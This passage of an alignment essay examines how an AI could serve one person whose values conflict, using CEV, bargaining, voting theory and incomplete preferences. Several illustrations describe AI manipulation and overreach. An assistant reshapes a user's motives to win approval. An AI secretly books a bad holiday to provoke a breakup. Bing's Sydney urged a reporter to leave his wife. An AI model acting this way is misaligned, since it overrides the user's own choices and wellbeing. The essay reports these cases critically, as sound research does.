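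Sobel also questioned how an adviser could become fully informed. He held that some lives can be judged only by someone who has lived them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The essayist Gwern, in *Against utilitarianism*, reconstructs the remaining options. An idealized Ana could live her possible lives one after another and remember each, but after thirty years as a hermit she would not experience family life as the actual Ana would. Or she could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel thought that someone who suddenly remembered so many lives might be unable to judge any of them as she had while living it, and that the process might drive her mad. He also worried that the idealized Ana, having known something close to perfection, would see the actual Ana's life as people might see their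 own after severe brain damage, and decide that the actual Ana would be better off dead.

Gwern thinks the worries about madness and despair rest on too human a picture of the idealized judge. He also points out that the argument assumes that the judge never makes a mistake. Personal CEV doesn't need that assumption. A commenter on Gwern's summary would accept disagreement among well-informed versions of a person. If some recommend one life and others another, perhaps the two lives are incomparable. That may well be true of Ana's two lives, but it doesn't give the AI a plan.

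### A parliament of possible selves

Muehlhauser and crazy88 answer Sobel with a *parliamentary model*, in which several versions or parts of a person make decisions by voting and trading. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had suggested a parliament in 2009 for people who are unsure which ethical theory is right. Each theory gets delegates, and according to Arbital, delegates who care strongly about one decision can spend much of their limited influence on it. For personal CEV, the AI would simulate many versions of Ana, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and appoint some of them as delegates.

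Unlike an opinion poll, this process lets the delegates trade. Suppose some delegates care most about music and others about family. The music delegates might give up every summer in exchange for the six weeks before each premiere, and the family delegates might accept because the children are at school in those weeks. If the delegates voted on each week separately, the majority might win every week, and they would miss this exchange.

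The model deals with the problem of too many voices by giving them a procedure for reaching a decision. It also avoids the amnesia, because no delegate has to live more than one life. But no delegate can compare her life with all the others from experience, so she may overvalue or undervalue parts of it. Muehlhauser and crazy88 think personal CEV might be useful despite such errors. They are less sure that the model can handle an adviser who thinks Ana would be better off dead.

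Yudkowsky thought that his correction for people's stronger reactions to losses would probably solve this last problem too. An adviser who compares Ana's life with her own sees an enormous loss. After the correction, the adviser would no longer judge from her own position and could see that modest improvements would bring the actual Ana great joy. Another commenter thought that an adviser who found Ana's life so limited should instead recommend raising Ana to the adviser's level.

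Yudkowsky also denied that there could be too many voices, since the only limit is how many the available hardware can model. But someone still has to choose the delegates. Muehlhauser and crazy88 warn that if most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, choosing delegates at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". The choice could also skew the result less dramatically. If the AI started seven of every ten extrapolations from weeks when Ana was absorbed in a new piece, the parliament would probably lean toward music because of how the AI had sampled her life.

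Each delegate is a whole person and may be as torn as the actual Ana. If the conflict is stable, many delegates will still want both lives and have no settled ranking to vote for. The AI would have to represent Ana's parts instead, with one delegate for her work and one for her family. As in Sebo's account, the parts need not be separate beings. Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, argues that a person's personas can conflict while the underlying mind remains unified, and that people should let their personas coexist democratically.

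Whether the delegates are versions of a person or parts of one, the AI has to compare what is at stake for each delegate. Muehlhauser and crazy88 concede in a note that even if the AI could put numbers on the preferences of each version of Ana, it would be unclear how to compare numbers between versions. One reader asked why a parliament should be an acceptable answer inside one person when nobody accepts a parliament of different people as a final solution to comparing their well-being. Trading helps because delegates can give up what they care about less for what they care about more without a common unit. But many trades would leave every delegate better off, and the delegates still have to settle on one.

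### What the AI would be serving

Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar (2023) think most proposals for aligning AI with a person skip over the person's inner conflicts. Their paper, *The self-unalignment problem*, uses a simple model of a mind: parts with different goals, a shared world model (one set of beliefs about how things work), and an aggregation mechanism that turns the parts' goals into actions. Ana's aggregation mechanism might be a mixture of habit, guilt and the nearest deadline. An AI that is supposed to do "what Ana wants" could then aim at several different things.

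The AI could serve whatever the mechanism produces, which means doing what the person asks. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine someone who asks an AI assistant to help them be more productive at work. The AI works out that friends, family, sport and art compete with work for their attention, and that they would probably work more, at least for a while, if they stopped caring about those things. It may understand that the person doesn't really want this, but it is trying to fulfil the request. The risk increases as the AI learns how the parts and the mechanism produce requests, because it can then gain approval by changing them.

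The AI could instead serve the parts directly and replace the person's own way of combining them with something better, such as a longer deliberation or a more efficient bargaining scheme. In the example for this target, someone asks for help choosing a holiday destination with their partner. The AI simulates years of the person's inner dialogue and concludes that they stay in the relationship only because they are afraid of living alone, and that on reflection they would want to break up. So it books somewhere horrible to start a fight. The AI may be right about the relationship, but the person asked for help with a holiday, and the AI has bypassed the process by which they make their own decisions.

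The remaining target is the whole system, with a large model learning the parts, the mechanism and the beliefs together, without an explicit account of how they fit. Kulveit and Hadshar think this is roughly what happens by default when designers ignore the problem. It is unclear what the AI should do with what it has learned. If it gives every component more computing power, the outcome may depend more on how the components grow than on what the person originally wanted.

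Kulveit and Hadshar give the example of Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which declared its love to a *New York Times* reporter and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. He presumably wanted to stay married, but he also wanted a shocking story, and he published one. By that standard, they think Sydney did pretty well. If designers don't specify how an AI should deal with a divided person, almost any behaviour can count as serving some part of them.

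### Parts that grow unequally

Bargaining is a method for value extrapolation that aims to serve a person's parts. Kulveit and Hadshar warn that giving every part more computing power first, to improve the bargaining, could turn out badly because the parts may not grow at the same rate.

Ana's wish to eat dinner with her children is easy to evaluate, since she is either at the table or not. Judging whether a quartet is worth keeping is much harder. If the AI gave both wishes a thousand times more computing power, the wish for dinner might support much the same conclusions as before, while the wish to compose might grow into a detailed plan for a life's work, with sophisticated arguments for every sacrifice. If computing power were scarce, the wish for dinner might have the advantage, because the AI could work out its implications with little computation. In both cases the balance would shift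 for reasons unrelated to how much Ana cares about either wish.

Other schemes have similar trouble. Kulveit and Hadshar consider an internal market whose currency is the computation spent on each value. This might give a larger share to values that are easy to compute, or put pressure on complex values to become simpler. Adding meta-preferences mostly moves the conflict up a level, since a person's preferences and meta-preferences can probably settle into many stable combinations. Kulveit and Hadshar think CEV at least aims at the right problem but is still far from anything an engineer could build.

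The best-developed mathematical result on this kind of bargaining concerns beliefs. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two parties, such as two countries or a couple buying a household robot, who jointly build a machine to act for them. They want its policy to be *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other. He shows that a policy is Pareto optimal only if it maximizes a weighted sum of the two parties' expected utilities, where the AI calculates each party's expectation using that party's own beliefs. As the machine makes observations, the weights change:

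current weight of party j = (starting weight of party j) × (probability that party j gave to what the machine has observed, given its actions)

A party that predicted the observations well therefore gains influence over the goals the machine pursues. Critch explains this as a bet. Alice and Bob own a robot that will soon find a cake. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If they split the cake, each gets 20. If Alice gets all of it when it looks red and Bob gets all of it when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the bet, but no robot with fixed weights would carry it out. The robot would split the cake whatever it saw if the weights were roughly equal, and would always give the whole cake to the same person if they were very unequal.

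If the parties share all their beliefs, they assign the same probability to the machine's observations, so the weights never change. The rule then becomes the fixed weighted sum that the economist John Harsanyi recommended for combining people's utilities. The parts in Kulveit and Hadshar's model share one world model, so Critch's shift would never happen there. But real people's beliefs seem to vary a little with their moods and surroundings, as Sebo observed.

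Suppose Ana's work part and family part start with equal weights. The work part gives a 20% chance that her daughter will still be upset a week after Ana misses a recital, and the family part gives an 80% chance. If her daughter is still upset, the work part's weight falls to 0.2 and the family part's rises to 0.8. If Ana misses another recital, and the predictions and the result are the same, the work part's weight falls to about 0.06. Ana loves music as much as before, and the AI has learned only that her work part was wrong about her daughter's feelings.

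Kulveit and Hadshar call this "somewhat cruel". They also suspect that it would favour simple values, since a part with limited computing power has to divide it between working out what it values and predicting the world. Critch could answer that both sides agreed to the bet and each expected to gain by it. That is a good answer for two countries, which keep their separate beliefs and interests, but it is less convincing for Ana, who would presumably rather have her mistake corrected than lose most of her influence as a composer because of it. Value extrapolation already calls for correcting false beliefs. If the AI does this before the parts bargain, they will have the same beliefs and the weights won't change. Otherwise, the part with the worse predictions will lose influence that later corrections don't restore.

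Critch also notes that the rule could describe what happens inside a single mind. Someone implicitly following it would come to favour one set of values as the beliefs attached to those values proved accurate. To that person, this might feel like discovering the answer to a moral question. If a long reflection convinced Ana that family matters more, she might have learned something about value, or the beliefs attached to her family side might just have proved more accurate.

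### A theory of agents made of agents

Kulveit later argued that researchers lack the mathematics to describe cases like this. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), which he wrote as a conversation with Anthropic's AI model Claude, he asks for a theory of agents made up of other agents, such as a company made up of departments. The theory should allow the whole and its parts to have different beliefs and to have goals about each other. He compares the subject today to the study of conflict before game theory, when people had scattered practical knowledge but no common formalism.

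Kulveit applies the idea to individual minds. Some people seem to live under an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives. He tries to keep his own desires in cooperative relationships where they "trust the whole". He would like a theory that describes what it means for a person to be kind to their parts, and what would make a change in their values fair. Such a theory would help with Ana, because a bargain can be Pareto optimal and still leave her music with almost nothing. But *Hierarchical Agency* states this aim without providing the theory.

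A reviewer of the post proposed a test under which a group of agents counts as one agent if, roughly, some single set of beliefs and goals would make the group's combined choice the best one available. A group can fail this test even when each member's choice makes sense individually. Suppose Ana keeps cancelling dinners to make room for work when she is in the studio, and keeps cancelling studio days to make room for dinners when she is at home. Each decision fits one of her wishes, but it may be hard to find a single aim that the whole pattern serves. If there were one, the AI could pursue it without holding a negotiation.

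Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, works on a similar idea that he calls coalitional agency. He prefers the word "coalitional" because coalitions usually contain smaller coalitions, as countries contain provinces, and he wants a theory that works at every scale. One project in his description of his research stream at the mentoring programme MATS treats a person's past, present and future selves as players in a mixed-motive game, where their interests partly agree and partly conflict. This is close to Sobel's problem of too many voices, except that the voices can affect one another. For example, Ana today can sign contracts that Ana next year has to honour. Few people work on these questions. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?* puts Ngo's and Kulveit's work in an agenda with an estimated five to ten full-time researchers.

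### Four lives for Ana

A numerical example shows why the details of a bargain matter. Suppose Ana could live mostly alone and compose, live mainly for her family, mix the two, or drift along without deciding. The AI has scored each life for her work part and her family part. She must choose one of the four as it stands, so the AI can't offer a lottery between them.

One way to choose is to add the two scores. Another is the Nash bargaining solution, which John Nash published in 1950. The AI first sets a *fallback point*, which is what each part gets if they don't agree. It rules out any life that is worse than the fallback for either part, multiplies the two parts' gains over the fallback, and chooses the life with the highest product. In the table, the fallback is zero for both parts except in the last column.

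| Life | Work | Family | Sum | Sum with work halved | Nash product | Nash product, fallback (0.5, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: solitary work | 1.0 | 0.25 | **1.25** | 0.75 | 0.25 | **0.075** |
| B: family life | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.10 | **0.95** | 0.24 | ruled out |
| C: mixed life | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.90 | **0.36** | 0.05 |
| D: drifting | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.04 | ruled out |

Adding the scores favours solitary work. But if the AI measures the work part on a scale half as long, so that 1.0 becomes 0.5, family life has the highest sum, even though nothing about Ana or her four lives has changed. The Nash solution gives the mixed life on both scales, because halving one part's scores halves every product and leaves their order unchanged. It also gives the mixed life if the fallback is drifting instead of zero.

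The Nash solution therefore looks well suited to Ana, who has no settled rate of exchange between music and family. But it gets this stability by ignoring how much each part has at stake. Suppose careful reflection showed that music matters half as much to Ana as the AI first thought, so that the shorter scale was correct. This discovery could change which option has the highest sum, but it would not change the Nash solution. Ignoring the size of the stakes is reasonable when two strangers bargain, because there may be no fact about whose stakes are larger. But one person can sometimes compare the stakes of her own parts. Ana may be quite sure that giving up composing would hurt her more than giving up tennis, and she would not want an AI to give tennis the same bargaining power.

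The result also depends on how many parts the AI identifies. Suppose it decides that Ana's work part is really two parts, one that wants to compose and one that wants solitude, and both score the four lives exactly as the work part did. With three parts and a fallback of zero, the product is 1.0 × 1.0 × 0.25 = 0.25 for solitary work and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216 for the mixed life. Solitary work now wins because the AI described the same wishes in more detail. A designer could prevent this by giving each of the two new parts half a share, but that would mean setting weights, much as Armstrong's method does.

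In the last column of the table, Ana's wishes are again unchanged, but the fallback is different. If the parts don't agree, the work part now gets 0.5 and the family part 0.1. This might describe a year in which she has already accepted several commissions, so the studio will take most of her time unless she acts. Family life and drifting drop out because they are worse for the work part than the fallback. The mixed life raises the work part's score only from 0.5 to 0.6, while solitary work raises it to 1.0, so solitary work has the higher product.

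Between two countries, the fallback is fairly clear, since each can walk away and build its own AI. Ana's parts can't walk away from each other, because they share one body and one calendar. The AI could use her present life as the fallback, but that favours whichever side has been getting its way. Drifting seems more neutral, though it might be a poor prediction of what she would do. Critch leaves the fallback to later work, pointing out that a policy of serving one party and ignoring the other is also Pareto optimal. He adds that a party has an incentive to exaggerate how well it would do without an agreement.

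Ana could do something similar without being dishonest. During a good week in the studio, she might accept two more commissions, and the fallback would favour work before the bargaining began. So before an AI uses her current commitments as the fallback, it should check whether she made them in a mood that favoured one side.

### Votes inside one person

The AI might try to avoid these numbers by using only the order in which each part ranks the options. Both parts put drifting last. Of the other three lives, Ana's work part ranks solitary work first, the mixed life second and family life third, and her family part ranks them in the opposite order. These rankings don't show whether each part considers the mixed life nearly as good as its first choice or barely better than its third, which the AI needs to know before it recommends a compromise. If the AI acted only on the preferences both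 parts share, it would rule out drifting but leave the other three lives unranked.

With three or more rankings, a person can end up with circular preferences, like Yudkowsky's pizza eater. In 1954 the mathematician Kenneth May reported an experiment in which he asked 62 college students to choose between imaginary marriage partners, two at a time. The first was very intelligent, plain and well off. The second was intelligent, very good-looking and poor. The third was fairly intelligent, good-looking and rich. Seventeen students made circular choices. May explained this as a kind of majority vote among criteria. The first partner beats the second on intelligence and wealth, the second beats the third on intelligence and looks, and the third beats the first on looks and wealth.

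The economist Kenneth Arrow had already proved a general theorem about voting. A review reprinted in *Selected Mathematical Reviews* (2022) describes his problem as finding a "social ordering" of options from the rankings of individuals. Arrow considered rules that work for any set of individual rankings of at least three options. He required that the result be a consistent and complete ranking, that it follow any unanimous preference, and that the order of two options depend only on how the individuals rank those two. He proved that a rule can meet all these conditions only if one individual is a dictator, whose strict preferences always win.

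The theorem also applies if the "individuals" are the criteria or parts of a single person. Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause made this connection in a 1986 essay about Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued in 1991 that much of the difficulty of collective choice carries over to individual choice. For Ana, the theorem means that an AI using only rankings must give up one of Arrow's conditions or let one part of her decide everything.

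But a person has better ways to avoid Arrow's theorem than an electorate does. Arrow's framework excludes information about how strongly anyone prefers one option to another, and Ana can often provide some. She can also accept an incomplete ranking, as Zhi-Xuan and co-authors recommend. Or she can reject the condition that the order of two options should depend only on how her parts rank those two. Nash's rule violates this condition when the fallback changes the choice between solitary work and the mixed life. So the theorem shows that the parts' rankings are not enough to determine the choice, but a divided person may still be able to choose well.

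The same difficulty can arise in a parliament. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord published a detailed version of Bostrom's idea in 2021. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) argues that if their delegates vote on many decisions separately, the resulting AI can have circular preferences. A single vote on an entire plan avoids this problem, but the outcome then depends entirely on the deal the delegates make before that vote.

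### What happens without a deal

In Bostrom's parliament, delegates negotiate as if a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. The parliament doesn't actually hold the lottery. This rule is meant to protect minorities, because without it any solid majority could do whatever it liked. Delegates expect that without a deal, every side would have some chance of taking complete control. Bargaining theorists call this a random-dictator baseline.

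For Ana's two parts, the baseline would be an even chance of solitary work or family life. The expected value would be (1.0 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.65 for the work part and (0.25 + 0.8) ÷ 2 = 0.525 for the family part. None of the four lives gives both parts at least that much. The mixed life comes close but gives the work part only 0.6. This fair-sounding baseline therefore rules out the compromise that looked best when drifting was the fallback.

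Cederborg found a much worse problem in the version of CEV that uses such a parliament for all of humanity. Suppose a tiny group of fanatics believes that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst punishment an AI can devise. The delegates act as if a lottery will decide, so they treat even a few votes for this punishment as giving it a real chance. The fanatics' delegates will give up that chance only in exchange for a high probability of a lesser punishment. The other delegates should agree if they prefer the lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum one. The lesser punishment can still be horrific, because a capable AI can always think of something far worse.

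Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a 2023 addition to Arbital's page on CEV. In his example, 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 to the others, the random-dictator baseline is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. They would do slightly better by giving the 1% control of all resources in return for a promise not to create hell. He called this more than sufficient reason not to use the baseline. He added that anyone who can't reliably notice such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

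The same thing can happen on a smaller scale among one person's parts. Suppose that Ana, after years of guilt about her family, has a weak part that wants to make her suffer for her music. A fair lottery would give it only a 5% chance of control, but if it won, it would burn her manuscripts and cut her off from her friends. If a good life is worth 1 to her other parts, suppose this outcome is worth −20. With the lottery as the baseline, they can expect 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05. A bargaining procedure that starts from this baseline would make large concessions to her guilt because of how much damage it could do. Someone who does this in ordinary life, perhaps by giving up one pleasure after another to quiet her self-hatred, probably needs help, and an AI should not take her arrangement as a model.

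Cederborg would remedy this by giving people influence over preferences that concern them. Under one version of his rule, the AI counts a preference about a man named Steve only if it expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI counting it. The fanatics could then no longer threaten the heretics, because the heretics don't approve of being punished.

This works much better between people than between parts. If the AI applied the rule to Ana's parts, it would disregard her wish to punish herself. But it would also disregard the smoker's wish to be rid of a craving, because nothing in the craving favours its removal. It would disregard Fred's wish to stop hating Steve for the same reason. Many meta-preferences are wishes to weaken or remove another part of oneself, and these are often the wishes a person most wants respected. A craving has no right, as Steve does,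 to have hostile wishes about it disregarded. The AI could count the smoker's wish and disregard Ana's, but it would need a reason to treat them differently. The most obvious reason is that the smoker, thinking calmly, would support the wish to quit, while Ana would not support the wish to suffer. The whole person makes that judgment, and the AI would need it before the parts could start to bargain.

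## Leaving unresolved questions to the person

If an AI needs Ana's own judgment before her parts can bargain, it could leave more of the decision to her. It would settle the questions it can by extrapolation and leave the rest to her. CEV's rule of leaving options open is a rough version of this idea. To apply the idea to one person, an AI needs a test for which questions are settled. It also needs a reason to give the unsettled questions to the actual Ana, who is busy and often tired, rather than to a wiser simulation of her.

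### The unanimity rule

The formal test uses a set of utility functions instead of one. The set might contain a function for each of Ana's parts, or for each extrapolated version of her. Under the *unanimity rule*, the AI ranks one option above another only if every function scores it at least as high and at least one scores it higher. For Ana's four lives, the rule again rejects drifting and leaves the other three unranked.

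Unlike the bargains' results, this answer stays the same if the AI measures the work part on a shorter scale or splits that part into two identical ones. A busy year doesn't change it either, because the rule has no fallback point to shift. The utility functions also don't have to represent rival selves. In *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, Mandler (2025) argues that a person's ranking has gaps because they consider several utility functions reasonable ways to decide, which fits Ana quite well.

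The standard theorem about such sets comes from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, in *Expected Utility Without the Completeness Axiom*, published in 2004. They consider a person who compares lotteries, meaning options with uncertain outcomes, and they drop the assumption that the person can rank every pair. If the person's preferences meet the other standard conditions of expected utility theory, and the outcomes meet a technical condition, then some set of utility functions U represents them:

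p is at least as good as q exactly when E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U

Here E_p[u] is the average score that u gives to the outcomes of p, weighted by their probabilities. So Ana can have gaps in her ranking and still treat risk in the usual way. For example, an even chance of solitary work or family life ranks above drifting, but it is unranked against the mixed life, which is worse for work and better for family than that gamble.

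More than one set of functions can represent the same preferences. Adding a weighted average of two functions in the set doesn't change the preferences, because whenever both functions favour an option, their average does too. So if the AI requires Ana's two parts to agree, it in effect requires every weighting of music against family to agree, including one that counts a minute of music for more than a year with her children.

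Often neither option is better on every value. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) compares preventing the Holocaust with having a piece of cake. Each option does better on one value, so a rule that compares the values separately can't rank them, although any decent person can. Wang suggests a set of functions that each combine all the values, with somewhat different weights. He takes the idea from Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. Each function represents a permissible way of weighing the values. If all the functions favour the same option, the AI has a preference. If they disagree, it has found a hard choice.

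The next table shows how much depends on the range of weights. The AI combines Ana's work and family scores, and each column gives work a different share of the total weight.

| Life | Work 35% | Work 45% | Work 55% | Work 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: solitary work | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| B: family life | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| C: mixed life | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| D: drifting | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

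If only weights from 45% to 55% are permissible, the AI can reject family life along with drifting, because solitary work and the mixed life both rank above family life throughout that range. If weights from 35% to 65% are permissible, family life ranks first at one end, so the AI leaves it for Ana to consider. Someone has to set the range. The AI must also put the two parts on a common scale again, so rescaling could change the answer. A cautious designer would start with a wide range and narrow it only where Ana has a clear view, as she would about the cake.

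Unanimity also gives every function a veto. Suppose the AI extrapolates a thousand Anas and one of them prefers drifting, perhaps because something went wrong in the extrapolation. The AI can then no longer reject drifting. A designer could settle for 95% agreement, but circular rankings would become possible again. A circle would need at least twenty options, since no consistent ranking can support every step of it, but Ana has well over twenty possible timetables.

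A recent criticism is that the theorem still assumes transitivity. Dubra and his co-authors drop only completeness, so their sets of functions can't describe someone whose strict preferences run in a circle. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), an experimental paper on choice under uncertainty, found incomplete and intransitive preferences together in the same data. Models that allow both are possible in principle, but according to the paper, nobody has yet put one in the form that the main theories of risk share or tested it on data. If Ana's preferences resemble those data, a set of utility functions makes them look more consistent than they are.

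### What the gaps cost

Someone with gaps in their ranking can be exploited, as Ana was when two swaps left her with a slightly worse studio year. John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, proposed a way to block the first swap. He describes someone who would not trade a pepperoni pizza for a mushroom one, or a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. This person behaves like a committee of two, one who wants pepperoni and one who wants mushrooms, who must both agree to any change. Nobody can lead the committee into a loss, because no member ever accepts one. Wentworth showed that a committee of this kind, with enough members, can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite list of options.

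On this reading, a person with no preference between two things prefers whichever they already have. That looks a lot like the aversion to losses that Yudkowsky wanted to correct for. It also has a drawback, which Wentworth acknowledged after Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, argued the point with him. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) explains the problem with pizza toppings, but it arises for Ana too. Suppose she has a plain studio year and could get one with a better studio, which both her parts prefer, but only by switching to a year at home first. She keeps the plain studio, because her work part vetoes the switch to home and her family part would veto the switch from there to the better studio.

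Her parts would do better to sign a contract in advance in which each waives one veto. If some swaps come up more often than others, the parts can waive their vetoes with chosen probabilities. Ana then ends up at home as often as before, and some of her plain studio years become better ones. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the parts have an incentive to keep making such contracts until they act like a single utility maximizer. If they are right, an AI that respects the gaps in Ana's ranking leaves her worse off by both parts' standards.

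Sami Petersen replies in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that the loss comes from considering one swap at a time. His agent looks ahead, compares whole plans, and picks any plan that no other available plan beats. It would make both swaps because it would see that going home first leads to the better studio, which beats keeping the plain one. It would still have no preference between a studio year and a year at home. Petersen proves that such an agent avoids sure losses and doesn't pass up sure gains, even under uncertainty. He also argues that its choices don't gradually fill in all its missing preferences. He imagines a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but that doesn't mean it preferred hay.

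An AI working for Ana can usually look ahead, so Petersen's reply applies to it. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is stronger for a system that must follow fixed preferences without foresight, and they acknowledge that their model assumes this. Their contracts also need swaps to be available in both directions, and Ana can't trade anything for a childhood that is over.

However, none of these rules gives the choice to Ana. Wentworth's committee keeps whatever it has, and Petersen's agent may pick arbitrarily among the plans that no other plan beats. With these rules, an AI can leave her preferences incomplete without making her exploitable, but letting her complete them requires a separate argument.

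### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang offers such an argument in *Hard Choices* (2017). She asks you to taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and supposes that neither tastes better to you. Whipped cream improves the pie, but you may still not like it more than the sorbet, so the two weren't equal before. Ignorance doesn't explain this, since you are the authority on what tastes better to you. The lack of a common unit doesn't explain it either, because a lifetime's achievement is plainly better than a slice of pie even though no unit measures both.

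Chang concludes that two options can be *on a par*, meaning that they are comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equal. This happens when they are very different in kind but close in overall value. Her example is two student papers that both deserve a B, one original but badly developed and the other solid but unoriginal. Ana's music and her family would be on a par if, as in the earlier example, a free afternoon improved one life without making it better than the other.

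The argument is more convincing about desserts than about lives, because you can hardly be wrong about which dessert tastes better to you, but Ana could be wrong about which life would be better for her. Chang replies that people can be certain enough for practical purposes that two options aren't equal and that neither is better. A minority of philosophers still hold that all hard choices come from ignorance. If they are right, a better-informed Ana would know which life would be better for her.

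If two options really are on a par, Chang thinks a person can do more than pick one. She distinguishes reasons that the world or our desires give us from reasons we create by an act of will. By committing herself to being close to her children, Ana gives herself a new reason for family life, which may then become what she has most reason to choose. Unlike a promise, this commitment doesn't need anyone else's acceptance, and she can withdraw it. She could also drift into one of the lives because it is easiest or would please her publisher, which is different from the fourth life in the table, where she never settles on anything. Chang considers both committing and drifting rational, though only commitment puts Ana herself behind the choice.

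Commitments can give people reasons only within the limits that other reasons set. People can't give themselves a reason to murder by committing to it. So under this theory, Ana could choose between her two ideals, but Fred couldn't justify his hatred, even by committing to it fully.

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang applies this to machines that make choices for people. She wants designers to build these machines to recognize hard choices. She thinks a machine may toss a coin when it is uncertain or when options can't be compared, but not when they are on a par. According to Wang, she proposes that the machine stop and wait for a person. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, she says that machines can't commit on our behalf, however sophisticated they are.

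Suppose an AI simulates Ana and predicts that she would probably commit to her family. If Chang is right, the AI should still ask her to choose before acting on that prediction, because the actual Ana doesn't yet have the reason that the commitment would create. Similarly, a reliable prediction that she will make a promise doesn't bind her to keep it.

The idea that people can create reasons by willing them is controversial. It implies that Ana could create a reason for family life today and one for solitary work tomorrow, which is odd. A weaker claim is enough to support handing the choice back to Ana. Wang distinguishes picking an option from *resolving* a hard choice, which means deliberating until you form a new preference. Doing this changes what a person wants, and Ana has an obvious claim to make that change herself.

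### Choosing without a standard

Ana could make one of Chang's commitments in an afternoon. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard describes a slower process, which concerns *intrinsic conflicts*, where seeing the worth of one thing gets in the way of seeing the worth of another. To deliberate, people need a point of view from which to weigh their options, but someone with an intrinsic conflict has only the two conflicting points of view and no neutral one from which to judge between them.

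When Ana is in the studio, she still sees why dinner matters, so her competition for hours is not an intrinsic conflict. It would be one if each side of her held the other in contempt. Callard thinks people work through intrinsic conflicts by aspiration, which means becoming someone who holds a new value. Over months or years, they try to acquire a value they only partly grasp, and the rival point of view loses its hold on them. For example, a student might take a music class in order to love music more than they do now, even though they can't yet fully explain what they hope to find.

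Callard's account creates a problem for extrapolation, because a simulated Ana who calmly weighs both lives has either left the conflict behind or is judging from one side of it. It also creates a problem for handing the question back to Ana, because if the AI asks her on a working morning, she will answer from whichever point of view she has then. The AI would do better to give her time to live by one value for a while and see whether her understanding of it grows.

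Callard and Chang also disagree about what guides the person. Callard thinks people who aspire to a value measure their present grasp of it against the better grasp they hope to have. They can therefore get it wrong, and their later selves set the standard. An extrapolated Ana who had learned to love family life more deeply might have something to teach the present Ana, but only if the present Ana is already trying to become that person.

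At the end of *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith argues that no later or wiser self has authority over you unless you give it that authority. He imagines someone who believes they should do whatever they would do with full information, and who then gets full information. Now they should do whatever they would do, but what they would do depends on what they think they should do, so the reasoning is circular. Carlsmith borrows Chang's terms and calls an approach to ethics *passive* if it treats every choice as an attempt to match an existing standard. He thinks that anyone who bases values on people's own attitudes also needs *active* choices, which create a standard, throughout their reflection as well as at the end of it.

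Carlsmith had a friend who worried that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self and the parts of him that produced it, because "Your counterfactual self does not bind you." Idealized selves can still be good advisers. Carlsmith imagines a ghostly version of himself that has unlimited patience and can travel anywhere in space and time, and says he would be inclined to listen if it told him not to do something. If the ghost copied and modified itself until it had built a civilization he couldn't understand, he would trust it less, and whether to defer to it would be up to him.

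On this view, the extrapolated versions of Ana inform her choice but don't decide it. One can tell her what thirty years of solitude were like, and another can describe a house full of grandchildren. She may follow either or neither, and disagreeing with them wouldn't in itself be a mistake.

The weak point is how she could do this without choosing arbitrarily. Carlsmith admits he has no worked-out answer, but he points out that you aren't indifferent to a creative choice the way you are when picking between two identical things. Jean-Paul Sartre faced the same difficulty when a student couldn't decide whether to join the Free French or stay with his mother. Sartre told him that he was free and should choose, which is hard to fault but doesn't help the student much.

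### When handing back goes wrong

The AI can't leave Ana's possible lives unranked without favoring one of them in the meantime. If she has already accepted several commissions and the AI waits for her to decide, she gets something close to solitary work, and after enough years she has in effect chosen it. Wentworth's committee has this bias toward the current course built in. The AI could instead reserve alternate months for work and family until she decides, but that amounts to choosing the mixed life for now. The AI can tell her what she gives up with each month of delay and ask which temporary arrangement she wants, which is a smaller question than how to live.

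Some choices can't wait for the person. Wang gives the example of a self-driving car, which might face many hard choices on one journey and would be useless and dangerous if it handed each of them to the driver. Ana's assistant could face a similar problem if her phone was off when a festival offered her a premiere on the night of her daughter's recital and wanted an answer within the hour. Wang considers two alternatives to asking the person. The AI could pick at random, or it could revise its own objectives until it had a preference, which he thinks might give machines control over value trade-offs that people should keep. For Ana, an answer she can reverse is usually better than either. The assistant could accept provisionally, or ask the festival for another day to decide. If neither is possible, a coin toss may be fine. Chang would object, but Wang thinks random choice is acceptable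 when less is at stake, such as when choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

Ana may also not want to make the choice. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that people sometimes have good reason to welcome machines that relieve them of responsibility for tragic choices. If Ana asked the AI to pick a life for her so that she never had to feel she had chosen against her children, she would still be deciding who makes the choice. An AI that insisted on returning the question to her would override that decision.

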